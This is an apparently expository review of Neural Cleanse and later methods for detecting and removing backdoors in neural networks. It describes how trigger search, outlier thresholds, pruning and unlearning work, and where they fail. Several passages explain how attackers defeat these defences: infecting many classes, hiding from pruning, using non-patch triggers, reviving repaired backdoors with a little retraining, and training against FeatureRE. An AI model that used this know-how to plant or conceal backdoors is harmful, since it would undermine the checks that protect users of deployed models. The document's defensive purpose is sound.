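The largest trigger the test can detect depends on how large a change the clean classes need. The test detected triggers covering up to 18% of the image on MNIST, which has ten classes, and up to 39% on YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues explain that networks with more classes tend to need larger changes to force images into a clean class, so a large trigger can still be unusually small by comparison. They add that people are more likely to notice a large trigger, though this helps only if someone looks at the images.

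*DeepInspect* reports worse results. Chen and colleagues ran the published Neural Cleanse code on GTSRB, and it missed triggers of 12 by 12 and 16 by 16 pixels, as well as one of 2 by 2, which should have been easy to detect. Their own method works without clean images, so to compare the two fairly they ran both on images recovered from the network itself. They report that the two methods perform about equally well when clean data is available. The misses therefore show how much Neural Cleanse depends on clean images, but they are weaker evidence of its limits when it has them.

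An attacker can also infect many classes, each with its own trigger. Wang and colleagues tried this with triggers in distinct colour patterns, and detection on GTSRB became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes were infected. The limits on three other datasets were between 29% and 37% of classes (3 of 10 on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face).

Medians tolerate several outliers but not an unlimited number. Suppose four classes in the invented example are infected and have masks of 12, 13, 14 and 15, while the other six keep their sizes. The median is still 56, but the MAD doubles to 12 and the index of the smallest mask falls from 4.9 to 2.5. If a fifth class is infected, with a mask of 16, the median drops to 36.5, the MAD rises to 23.5 and the index falls to 0.7, so the test flags none of the infected classes. In real networks, the test fails at a smaller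 fraction of infected classes because the mask sizes of clean classes vary more.

Wang and colleagues expected that infecting too many classes would weaken the network, but they saw this only on YouTube Face, where triggers became noticeably less reliable once more than 15.6% of the classes were infected. MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig networks could hold a trigger for every class with no loss of accuracy on clean images. An attacker who knows about the test can therefore defeat it on those networks with little downside.

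In these experiments the search still found the right triggers, and only the last calculation failed. On GTSRB, every infected class had a smaller mask than every clean class, and the reconstructed triggers looked similar to the originals. An operator should therefore look at the full list of mask sizes as well as the index. A group of small masks separated by a wide gap from the larger ones is suspicious even if no class has an index above 2.

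Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender inspect the reconstructed triggers by eye. A compact coloured patch in a corner, unrelated to the class it produces, is more suspicious than a pattern resembling an object of that class, like the airplane that *Pick your Poison* found on CIFAR-10. But inspection has limits, because the reconstructed triggers for the Trojan Attack networks looked nothing like the attacker's, and few people will examine 1,283 images carefully.

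The operator can also skip the decision and patch every class, using the trigger that step one found for each one. Wang and colleagues tried this on a GTSRB network in which all 43 classes were infected. The average attack success rate fell to 2.83%, and they report similar benefits on the other networks. If the operator is going to use the network anyway, this is safer than relying on the threshold.

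### How the threshold did in other people's tests

A threshold of 2 separated clean from infected networks well among the six original networks. Other researchers have mostly not found a gap between the two groups in the same place.

Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) needed a reliable detector for testing the new attack in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, so they first measured how well Neural Cleanse worked on clean networks and ordinary backdoors. They ran each search three times from different starting points and kept the smallest trigger. This guards against a poor local optimum, which can make the method miss even the patch triggers it was designed for, according to *Pick your Poison*.

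With the threshold at 2, the test flagged 6 of 10 clean GTSRB networks built on MobileNet, a compact design for phones. Tian and colleagues called the choice of threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't require a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen infected network has a higher index than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

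| Network design | AUC on CIFAR-10 | AUC on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MobileNet | 0.80 | 0.84 |

These results are good, even though the test had flagged most of the clean MobileNet networks. The index does help distinguish infected networks from clean ones, but the best threshold varies with the design and the dataset. A defender with a single suspect network can't determine that threshold. Training several clean networks of the same design would show what index is normal, but a defender with the data and computing power for that could use one of the clean networks instead.

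The index became less informative on deeper networks. Qiu and colleagues tested one clean and one infected network for each combination of four designs and two datasets, using the small, simple triggers described earlier. The test classified both networks correctly in only one of the eight combinations, VGG19 on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, it flagged both the clean and the infected versions of VGG19 and ResNet101. In the other five combinations, it flagged neither network.

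Neural Cleanse flagged three of eight infected networks and two of eight clean ones. One network per cell is too few for a precise error rate, but the gap between clean and infected networks also shrank as the networks got deeper, so a different threshold would help less here than in the MobileNet tests. Qiu and colleagues still judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined.

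*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) compares detectors without a threshold, by how often each ranks the target class first. It reports that Neural Cleanse ranked the target class first in 35.1% of infected networks and among the top three in 43.2%. K-Arm, a later method that concentrates its search on the most promising classes, ranked it first in 79.6%. The figure was 80.0% for MM-BD, a detector that needs no images, and 86.7% for the paper's own method.

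The comparison puts Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage because only one of the three attacks uses a small patch. The others blend a faint pattern over the whole image or warp it slightly, and Neural Cleanse wasn't designed for either. A method that found every patch and nothing else would score about a third. But the mix of attacks can't fully explain the result, since Neural Cleanse found no target class in any of the DenseNet networks for GTSRB and CIFAR-100, so it probably missed some patches too.

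Jindal and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse can't distinguish clean from backdoored versions of the image-text model CLIP, because the reconstructed triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time throughout. But the search is designed to keep the success rate that high, and the verdict depends on mask size. The average mask size they report for the backdoored class ranged from 575 to 4,896 across four attacks, while the corresponding average in clean models was 9,875. These averages suggest that mask size still helps distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, though they don't show how often a threshold would classify an individual model correctly.

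The largest public testing programme for such detectors was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2019. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, attribute many false alarms to natural triggers. These are strong features that a network learned in ordinary training and that can make it classify images of one class as another. A small mask may therefore mark a change that really does force the class, even though nobody planted it.

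A tool called Ex-Ray checks whether a reconstructed trigger is natural by comparing the neurons it affects with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets mostly overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. Reese and colleagues report that adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, which suggests that false alarms made up a large share of its errors.

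In four of the programme's image-classification rounds in 2020 and 2021, newer methods based on trigger reconstruction achieved AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93 for teams from Purdue University and SRI International, and between 0.61 and 0.71 for a team from Indiana University. One of the SRI methods, TopoTrigger, replaces the fixed threshold with a classifier that is trained on networks already known to be clean or infected and considers the shape and colour of the reconstructed trigger. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training networks. Training such a classifier requires many labelled networks, but the user in *Neural Cleanse* has only one network and some clean images.

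## Step three: remove the backdoor and check that it is gone

After step two, the operator has at least one flagged class and a reconstructed trigger for it. Wang and colleagues use that trigger in three kinds of repair. A filter blocks suspicious images without changing the network. Pruning switches off some neurons. Unlearning changes the weights through further training.

### Filtering incoming images

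A filter is useful when the network has to stay in service until it can be properly repaired. For each image, the filter measures the average activation of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. The operator first runs clean images through the network and picks a threshold that few of them exceed. The filter then rejects any image above the threshold. If the application needs an answer for every image, the filter can return a safe default label instead.

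Wang and colleagues tested the filter on equal numbers of clean images and images with the original trigger. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of the triggered images on each of the four BadNets networks. Random colours in the square did not weaken the filter, which then missed fewer than 0.01%. On the two Trojan Attack networks it missed 4.3% and 28.5%, and it missed far more when the researchers set it to reject fewer clean images. In those two networks the reconstructed and original triggers activate mostly different neurons, so the filter partly measures the wrong neurons.

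A filter that rejects 5% of clean images makes a lot of mistakes in daily use. If 10 out of every 10,000 images carry the trigger, the filter would reject about 500 clean images to stop about 10 triggered ones. That might be tolerable for a week at a door with a face scanner, where a guard can check the people it turns away, but it would be a poor permanent solution.

### Pruning neurons

Pruning a neuron means setting its output to zero whenever the network runs. Wang and colleagues prune neurons in order of how strongly they respond to the reconstructed trigger, strongest first, until that trigger stops working. This requires running images through the network but no training, so it suits an operator with little computing power.

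On the traffic-sign network (GTSRB), pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the attack success rate close to zero and reduced accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. That 30% is far more than the 1% of neurons that are enough to activate the backdoor. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, because lower-ranked neurons can still activate the backdoor after the top-ranked ones are removed.

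MNIST and PubFig gave similar results, with 10% to 30% of neurons pruned. Pruning worked much less well on YouTube Face, where accuracy had dropped from 97.55% to 81.4% by the time the attack success rate fell to 1.6%. The layer has only 160 neurons, and many of those that respond to the trigger also help to recognise faces.

The choice of layer mattered a great deal. When the researchers instead pruned the last convolutional layer, which comes earlier in the network and still works on local features of the image, the attack success rate fell below 1% on all four BadNets networks. Accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points, and they never had to prune more than 8% of the neurons. An operator should therefore try several layers before accepting a large loss of accuracy.

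Trojan Square shows how this repair can fail without the operator noticing. After Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the original trigger still worked 87.3%. Pruning had removed the neurons that the reconstructed trigger relied on, while the original trigger mostly used others.

The researchers could see this because they had the attacker's trigger. A real operator would have seen only the 10.1% and would probably have concluded that the repair had nearly succeeded. On GTSRB that conclusion would have been correct, because the two success rates fell together. The operator can't tell from the success rate of the reconstructed trigger alone which case applies. Any repair must bring that rate down, but a low rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

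An attacker who expects pruning can also prepare for it. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, studied a version of pruning that needs no reconstructed trigger and removes the neurons least active on clean images. It reduced the success of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%. They then trained a backdoored network in which clean and triggered images activate the same neurons. Pruning still disabled the backdoor eventually, but by then accuracy on clean faces was below 23%. Neural Cleanse ranks neurons by their response to the trigger instead, but it would probably have the same problem, because every neuron it removed would also help classify clean images.

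### Unlearning the trigger

Unlearning is the repair to choose if the operator can afford some training. Wang and colleagues got their best results with it, and it worked on the Trojan Attack networks too. The recipe is short:

1. Take a random 10% of the clean training images. For GTSRB that is about 3,500.
2. Stamp the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of them, about 700, and keep their correct labels.
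3. Train the network on the whole sample for one epoch, meaning a single pass through it.

The attacker trained the network to misclassify images that carry the trigger. In the retraining data, a stop sign stamped with the trigger is labeled "stop sign", so training adjusts whichever weights produce the wrong answer. The operator doesn't have to decide which neurons or layer to change.

Results hardly depended on the amount of data or the share of stamped images. The researchers made an exception for PubFig and used all of its training images, because it has only 5,850. Removing the backdoor this way takes more computation than pruning, but 10 to 100 times less than training a new network.

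The table gives the results for all six networks. Each attack success rate measures how often the attacker's original trigger works, even after unlearning with the reconstructed one. The last two columns are controls, one where the researchers stamped the original trigger on the images instead of the reconstructed one, and one where they trained on clean images only.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after | Control: original trigger | Control: clean images only |
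|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.54% | 97.69% | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 96.51% | 92.91% | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.50% | 97.90% | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.00% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 95.69% | 97.38% | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 70.80% | 79.20% | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 71.40% | 78.80% | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

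Unlearning cut every backdoor's success rate to 6.70% or less. It also worked on Trojan Square, where pruning had failed. The original trigger's success rate fell to 3.70%, even though unlearning had trained the network on a trigger that looks nothing like the original.

The changes in accuracy have little to do with the trigger. The GTSRB model lost 3.6 points, the largest drop in the table, but it lost 4.5 points in the control, which used only clean images, so the extra epoch of training is the likelier cause. The Trojan Attack networks gained about 8 points. The attack had lowered their accuracy from 77.2%, and all three kinds of retraining raised it to around 79%.

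Unlearning with the original trigger did slightly better on most of the networks. The gap in attack success was widest on YouTube Face (0.00% against 6.70%) and PubFig (1.41% against 6.09%). Later experiments found a much larger difference in how well the two repairs last.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the repair on the four BadNets tasks with randomly coloured squares. The attack success rate fell below 4.2% on every task, and accuracy dropped by up to 3.1 points. When they repaired the classes that step two had wrongly flagged in YouTube Face and Trojan Square, accuracy fell by less than 1%.

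### Why clean images remove one kind of backdoor and leave the other

The last column of the table shows the effect of retraining on clean images without first searching for a trigger. This nearly removed the Trojan Attack backdoors, but every BadNets backdoor still worked more than 93% of the time.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg explain why a backdoor can survive training on clean images. In a network with a BadNets backdoor, the neurons that detect the trigger are mostly inactive on clean images. Changing their weights would therefore do little to reduce the training loss, and gradient descent can't change a neuron's weights unless the neuron is active on at least one training image.

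The Trojan Attack relies on a few neurons that were already in the clean network. Wang and colleagues suggest that this makes the backdoor easy to disable, since resetting those neurons is enough. BadNets training changes all the layers, so there is more to undo. The two explanations are compatible if clean images also activate the neurons that the Trojan Attack uses. This seems likely, but neither paper measured it directly.

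Arazzi and Nocera apply similar reasoning to triggers that cover the whole image. These triggers overlap heavily with features that clean images already activate, so a short round of training on clean images can suppress them. If the reconstructed mask is compact, their method trains the model on correctly labelled images stamped with the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, but if the mask is large and diffuse, it uses clean images alone.

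The contrast is less clear in *Fine-Pruning*. Retraining on clean images lowered the success rate of a traffic-sign backdoor only from 99.1% to 92.1%, which agrees with the table, but it lowered that of a speech-recognition backdoor from 77% to 43.5% and that of a face-recognition backdoor from 100% to zero.

That last network had the same design and task as Wang and colleagues' YouTube Face network, yet their backdoor still worked 95.10% of the time. *Fine-Pruning* used a pair of sunglasses as the trigger instead of a small square in the corner, and retrained the network until it converged instead of stopping after one epoch. Either difference could explain the result. The figures above 93% are therefore evidence only about small corner patches and brief retraining, and longer retraining may do better against other triggers.

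Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg found that pruning inactive neurons and then retraining on clean images worked better than clean retraining alone. The attack success rate fell to 28.8% for the traffic-sign backdoor and 2% for the speech backdoor. The traffic-sign attack is harder to suppress because any wrong answer counts as a success. This approach needs no reconstructed trigger, so it can still be used when step one has failed. But Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell rapidly when they tried it on their GTSRB network.

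### Several triggers for one class

An attacker can train a model so that several triggers produce the same class. Step one returns only one trigger per class, so a single repair may leave the others working.

Wang and colleagues tested this with nine white squares on GTSRB, one in each corner, one on each edge and one in the centre, all aimed at the same class. Each worked more than 90% of the time. As expected, one run of detection and unlearning found and repaired only one. They then repeated the procedure on the repaired network, and after three rounds each trigger worked less than 5% of the time. Repeated repair also brought the success rates below 1% on MNIST, 5% on YouTube Face and 4% on PubFig.

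Three rounds can reconstruct at most three triggers for the class, so unlearning must also have weakened triggers that the search never found. The nine squares differed only in position, which probably helped. Nine unrelated patterns might need more rounds.

Repeating the search is worthwhile even if the operator has no reason to suspect a second trigger. It is a better check than retesting the old reconstructed trigger because it looks for any small trigger that works on the network now. The search always finds a trigger, even for a clean class, so the operator checks whether the mask for the repaired class has grown to a normal size. Like the first search, the repeated one will miss any backdoor that step one can't represent.

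### Whether the backdoor stays removed

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retested Neural Cleanse on an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10 and got the same basic result. Neural Cleanse lowered the success rate of a BadNets backdoor from 99.70% to 1.40% and reduced accuracy by 0.3 points. It did nothing against SIG, an attack that poisons images without changing their labels, which still succeeded 99.57% of the time.

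A network can have a low attack success rate straight after the repair and still retain part of the backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by training repaired networks a little further on a small set of mostly clean images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The same training had little effect on a network that had never had a backdoor, whose attack success rate afterwards was 0.20% for a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10. So if the attack comes back in a repaired network, part of the original backdoor must have survived the repair.

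The result depended on which trigger the repair had used, although the attack success rates before the brief retraining were too close to tell the two repairs apart. After unlearning with a reconstructed trigger, the rate was 1.08%, and retraining raised it to 100%. After unlearning with the attacker's original trigger, the rate was 0.94%, and retraining raised it only to 1.08%.

Wang and colleagues concluded from the original-trigger control in their table that unlearning with the reconstructed trigger is a good approximation to unlearning with the original. That is true of the attack success rate immediately after the repair, but the repair may well not last as long.

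To find out why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network with those of the repaired one in different proportions and measured how well the trigger worked on each mixture. If the repair had used the original trigger, the attack stayed weak until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. With other repairs, the attack's success rate tended to recover to over 20% once the backdoored share passed one half. They think most repairs stop too early, at weights where the trigger no longer works but which are still so close to the backdoored ones that a little training in the wrong direction can bring the backdoor back.

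One proposed method is a sturdier form of unlearning that still uses reconstructed triggers. At each step, it computes the training update as if the network had moved part of the way back towards its backdoored state, which pushes the final weights further from that state. In the original BadNets test, the attack's success rate rose from 1.14% after this repair to 3.90% after retraining. Zhu and colleagues got much worse results with the same method. In their tests, the BadNets success rate returned to 58.10%, and the average over ten attacks was 45.18%.

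Zhu and colleagues' other results agree with the earlier finding. When they unlearned with reconstructed triggers, the average attack success rate rose from 25.49% after the repair to 68.33% after brief retraining. With the original triggers, it rose from 0.44% to 10.04%, mostly because one attack, which uses reflections as triggers, returned to 70.80%. Even unlearning with the attacker's own trigger therefore doesn't guarantee a lasting repair.

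Both sets of experiments reconstructed triggers with a newer method called BTI-DBF, and neither team reports retraining a network repaired with Neural Cleanse. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who measured how much backdoor-related activity remains inside a repaired network, on a scale from 0 to 1. For BadNets, the network repaired with Neural Cleanse scored 0.46 and the one repaired with BTI-DBF scored 0.16. A low score doesn't guarantee a lasting repair, since the BTI-DBF network's backdoor returned to 88.60% after retraining. But these figures give no reason to expect a Neural Cleanse repair to last longer, so it is safer to assume it would be just as fragile.

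If the operator repairs the network and never trains it again, nobody can retrain the backdoor into it. The danger is greater if the operator later adapts the network to a new task with outside images, because a few poisoned ones might be enough to restore the backdoor. In that case, it would be sensible to run all three steps again after the new training.

Both teams also revived backdoors without changing the weights, by adding specially computed alterations to triggered images. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, this worked 56.19% of the time on average after repair with BTI-DBF, compared with 1.47% after unlearning with the original triggers.

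Other patterns may also activate what remains of a backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested networks after repairs, including unlearning, that had cut the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing. Different alterations still produced the target class more than 90% of the time. These alterations were computed separately for each image, and such adversarial examples can fool clean networks too. However, they shifted the network's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger had, which makes a surviving backdoor the better explanation but doesn't show how much of the 90% is due to it.

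Most of this evidence comes from small images. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. In more than 3,000 experiments of their own, how well a defence worked varied substantially with the dataset, the network and the attack. A success rate of 1.40% on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how the defence would perform on a network for large photographs.

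*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports the same fragility in a much larger model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights and answers questions about images. After repairs based on pruning, further training with as few as 50 poisoned examples brought the backdoor back to a high success rate.

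## Where the method fails on image classifiers, and later repairs

The repairs in step three depend on step one finding a trigger that activates the backdoor. Large triggers and many infected classes disrupt only the comparison in step two, because the search in step one still finds the trigger. Other backdoors defeat the search, which assumes that the trigger is a fixed patch of pixels that works on every image. The search also assumes that the operator has clean images and the network's weights. Finally, Neural Cleanse assumes that any unusually small trigger was planted, and when that is wrong, it raises a false alarm about a clean network.

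### Triggers that work on only some images

An attacker can train a trigger to work on only one class, so that a sticker makes the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but has no effect on other signs. Step one looks for a change that moves images of every class into the target class. Because the sticker moves only one class, the search has to find another way to move the rest, and the resulting mask will probably be about as large as those for clean classes. The anomaly index would then be below 2, and the operator would miss the backdoor.

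Wang and colleagues expected this problem and proposed searching over pairs of classes. For each pair, the search uses only source-class images and looks for the smallest change that moves them into the target class. The outlier test then compares the trigger sizes of all the pairs. They tried this on one MNIST network with one infected pair and report that detection and repair both worked. One test on their simplest task is weak evidence of how often the pairwise search would raise false alarms elsewhere.

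Searching every ordered pair of classes also takes much longer. The traffic-sign network has 43 × 42 = 1,806 such pairs, so a search that took ten minutes would take about seven hours. For YouTube Face, with 1,283 classes, the 5.2-hour search would take roughly nine months. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer scheme could reduce the increase in computing time from a factor of $N$, the number of classes, to a factor of $\log N$, but they left the evaluation to future work.

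More comparisons also produce more false flags. By the calculation in step two, about 41 of the 1,806 pairs would fall below the threshold by chance. Some pairs of classes are also naturally close. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) gives an example in which the trigger that moves one class into another comes from natural features of the images but is about as small as a planted one.

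That paper's K-Arm method reduces computation by working on one candidate at a time. It tracks how much each trigger has shrunk and usually continues with the candidate that is shrinking fastest, but it sometimes chooses at random so that candidates that shrink slowly at first are tried again. The random choices matter because mask size early in the search can be misleading. In one backdoored network, the target class still had a larger trigger than many clean classes after several rounds and stood out only later. A quick first pass that kept only the classes with the smallest masks could have dropped it. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class, including Neural Cleanse.

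The number of combinations grows further in object detection, where a network draws boxes around several objects in one picture and labels each one. The search must cover the victim object, the target class and the trigger's location. In one TrojAI round, teams had ten minutes per network, while scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average. A method called ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by first selecting the most likely pairs of classes, then focusing on the boxes that responded most. It averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

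Some attacks have no trigger. The attacker adds one photograph of a car to the training data with the label "cat". The trained network then misclassifies that photograph and behaves normally on everything else. Subtler versions leave all the labels correct and slightly alter a few cat pictures so that the network's internal features for them resemble those of the car. The harm is limited to one image or object, but that may be all the attacker wants.

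Neural Cleanse fails against attacks that have no pattern for it to reconstruct. In *CLEAR*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues tested it and three other defences on networks infected by four such attacks, and none of the defences detected any of them. The triggers Neural Cleanse reconstructed looked like the diffuse patterns it finds in clean networks.

Their own method looks for a "pocket", a small region in which the network has bent the boundary between two classes around the attacker's photograph. It works on features, the numbers that the network computes from an image in one of its later layers. For a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, the search starts from the features of five clean images of class $s$, chosen at random from the 50 that the network classifies most confidently. It then moves these five points, $p_1$ to $p_5$, to minimise

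$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \ell\big(f(p_i), s\big) \;+\; \ell\big(f(\bar{p}), t\big) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \|p_i - \bar{p}\|^2$$

where $\bar{p}$ is their average, $f$ is the rest of the network, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and $\alpha$ is a weight. The first term keeps the five points in class $s$, the second pushes their average into class $t$, and the third keeps the points close together. Success means that the search has found a spot of class $t$ surrounded by class $s$. If more than half of the searches from different starting points succeed, the method declares the network backdoored.

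It detected between 87% and 100% of the backdoored networks on two sets of small and medium-sized tasks, and between 60% and 95% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Zhu, Ning and colleagues don't report how often it flags clean networks, which an operator would also need to know.

The repair retrains the network on clean images together with the pocket points, labelled with their original class. When the attacker had trained the whole network with the flipped label, 40% of the CIFAR-10 networks still misclassified the photograph after this repair, compared with all of them after retraining on clean images alone.

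### Triggers that are not patches

A mask and a pattern can describe a sticker but not a photographic filter, which changes every pixel to a new colour that depends on the old one. Another attack, WaNet, warps the image very slightly. An input-aware attack uses a neural network to draw a different pattern in a different place on each image. In all these cases, Neural Cleanse is likely to find masks of ordinary size and classify the backdoored model as clean.

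Researchers disagree about how well Neural Cleanse handles even plain patches. *TABOR* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse "almost completely fails" when the size, shape and location of the trigger vary, whereas Wang and colleagues had detected triangles, checkerboards and squares in nine positions. TABOR adds more penalty terms to the search and rates the quality of each reconstructed trigger to reduce false alarms, but it still looks for a fixed pattern of pixels. *BEAGLE* (2023) found that a search method that works against one attack may fail against another, so a scanner does poorly without information about the attack.

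Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved the search from pixels to features. They split the network at its last convolutional layer into $A$, which turns an image into features, and $B$, which turns the features into an answer. They found that a trigger tends to push a certain group of features to nearly the same values whatever the image shows. A filter used as a trigger may change the pixels of a dog image and a truck image quite differently and still have this effect on their features.

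Their method, FeatureRE, therefore searches for two things together. One is a trigger function $F$, a neural network that transforms a whole image. The other is a mask $m$ that selects features instead of pixels:

$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \ell\Big(B\big((1-m)\odot a + m \odot t\big),\, y_t\Big), \qquad t = \operatorname{mean}\big(m \odot A(F(X))\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|F(X)-X\| \le \tau_1, \quad \operatorname{std}\big(m\odot A(F(X))\big) \le \tau_2, \quad \|m\| \le \tau_3$$

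Here $X$ is the set of clean images, $a$ is the features of a clean image, $y_t$ is the class under test, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The blending formula is the one Neural Cleanse applies to pixels. Here it replaces the selected features with $t$, their average value in transformed images, to test whether this is enough to make the classifier predict $y_t$. The first constraint keeps each transformed image close to the original. The second requires the selected features to have nearly the same values in all transformed images, and the third limits the share of features the mask can select, by default to 5%.

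FeatureRE declares the network backdoored if the result forces the class more than 80% of the time within these limits. It doesn't compare classes with one another, so it avoids the anomaly index's problem with very few classes. However, the verdict depends on three limits chosen in advance. Loosening the first from 0.15 to 0.35 raised the number of false alarms from one to three in 20 clean networks.

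To compare methods, Wang, Mei and colleagues trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 for each attack, so a detector that labeled every network clean would be 50% accurate. ABS scans for individual neurons that can force the network to predict a particular class.

| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 95% | 95% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
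| Photographic filter | 83% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 93% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 78% | 73% | 50% | 73% | 93% |
| Input-aware pattern | 58% | 55% | 50% | 55% | 95% |

The comparison includes TABOR and K-Arm, which use Neural Cleanse's description of a trigger, but not Neural Cleanse itself. K-Arm detected patch triggers perfectly but flagged no networks with filter triggers. FeatureRE also searches pairs of classes. In another test, where the trigger makes a network classify images of each class as the next class, FeatureRE caught nine of ten backdoored networks and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones.

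FeatureRE needs only ten clean images per class, although its accuracy drops sharply with fewer. To repair a network, it reverses the sign of the selected features whenever the network runs. This cut the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% and barely affected accuracy. The weights do not change, so the backdoor remains and the protection lasts only as long as the sign reversal is in place. Attackers who know a defence can train against it, and when the researchers tried this on FeatureRE, its detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%.

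*UNICORN* (2023) generalises the search further, so that one framework can cover pixel, signal and feature triggers. It trains one network to convert images into another representation, where a mask and pattern may describe the trigger more simply, and a second network to convert them back. Reese and colleagues report that its reconstructed triggers succeed 95.60% of the time on average. Searches of this kind also succeed on clean classes, so that figure is not evidence of good detection.

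A recovered trigger that works may also differ from the attacker's. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared triggers from FeatureRE and UNICORN with those of an input-aware attack and found clear differences, even in their effect on features. They attribute this to searching for the backdoor's features first, which forces the defender to guess the target class and the form of the trigger. The defender can instead start from the clean images they already have.

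Their method, BTI-DBF, first learns which features the network needs for its normal task. With $A$ and $B$ as before, it finds a mask $m$ over the features that minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(B(A(x)\odot m),\, y\big) - \ell\big(B(A(x)\odot(1-m)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

over clean images $x$ with correct labels $y$. The network should answer correctly from the selected features and wrongly from the rest. A second network then learns to alter images slightly so that the selected features stay the same and the remaining ones change as much as possible. Neither stage names a target class, so there is no loop over classes and the cost doesn't multiply with their number.

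The assumption that leftover features belong to a backdoor is questionable for a clean network, which may have its own. Xu and colleagues use the method to repair suspect networks and to clean incoming images, not to decide whether a network is infected. A repair based on the method can also be reversed, as in the retraining experiments in step three.

### Working without clean images

An operator without clean images can't start the first step of Neural Cleanse. DeepInspect, a detector by Chen and colleagues, missed fewer triggers than Neural Cleanse under these conditions. It makes its own substitute images for every class, much as the attacker in the Trojan Attack makes retraining images.

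DeepInspect then trains a single generator for all classes. The generator takes random numbers $z$ and a class $t$, and returns a trigger $G(z,t)$ to add to an image. Its training combines three losses. One is low when the trigger forces class $t$, another rewards stamped images that the network accepts with high confidence, and the last penalises size beyond a limit:

$$\max\big(0,\; \|G(z,t)\|_1 - \text{limit}\big)$$

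The loss weights are set so that the triggers succeed at least 95% of the time. As in Neural Cleanse, a class with an unusually small trigger is suspicious.

DeepInspect's shared generator saves time when there are many classes. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster on MNIST, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster on an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times faster on a face-recognition network with 2,622. Neural Cleanse also missed all three MNIST networks in which one trigger sent images to a random class from a set, while DeepInspect missed only the one with seven target classes.

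Retraining on the substitute images lowered the attack success rate to between 7.4% and 9.7% in five networks, with almost no loss of accuracy. Real clean images worked better, lowering the rate to about 3%.

Chen and colleagues also describe DeepInspect as a black-box method, one that needs only the network's confidence scores. This claim is less convincing, because training the generator by gradient descent normally requires calculating how the network's output responds to small changes in its input, which takes either the weights or a very large number of queries. The paper doesn't explain how to do it from scores alone. The evidence supports DeepInspect for operators without data, but an operator without the weights shouldn't count on it.

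### Small triggers that nobody planted

In the failures described so far, Neural Cleanse misses an infected network. It can also flag a clean network as infected, and natural triggers cause many of these false alarms in step two.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet and found 315 triggers that no one had planted, with at least one in every model. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9% of the picture, made a standard ImageNet network assign 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs to one class. The planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. In a model that rates film reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" made the model classify 90% of the tested positive reviews as negative.

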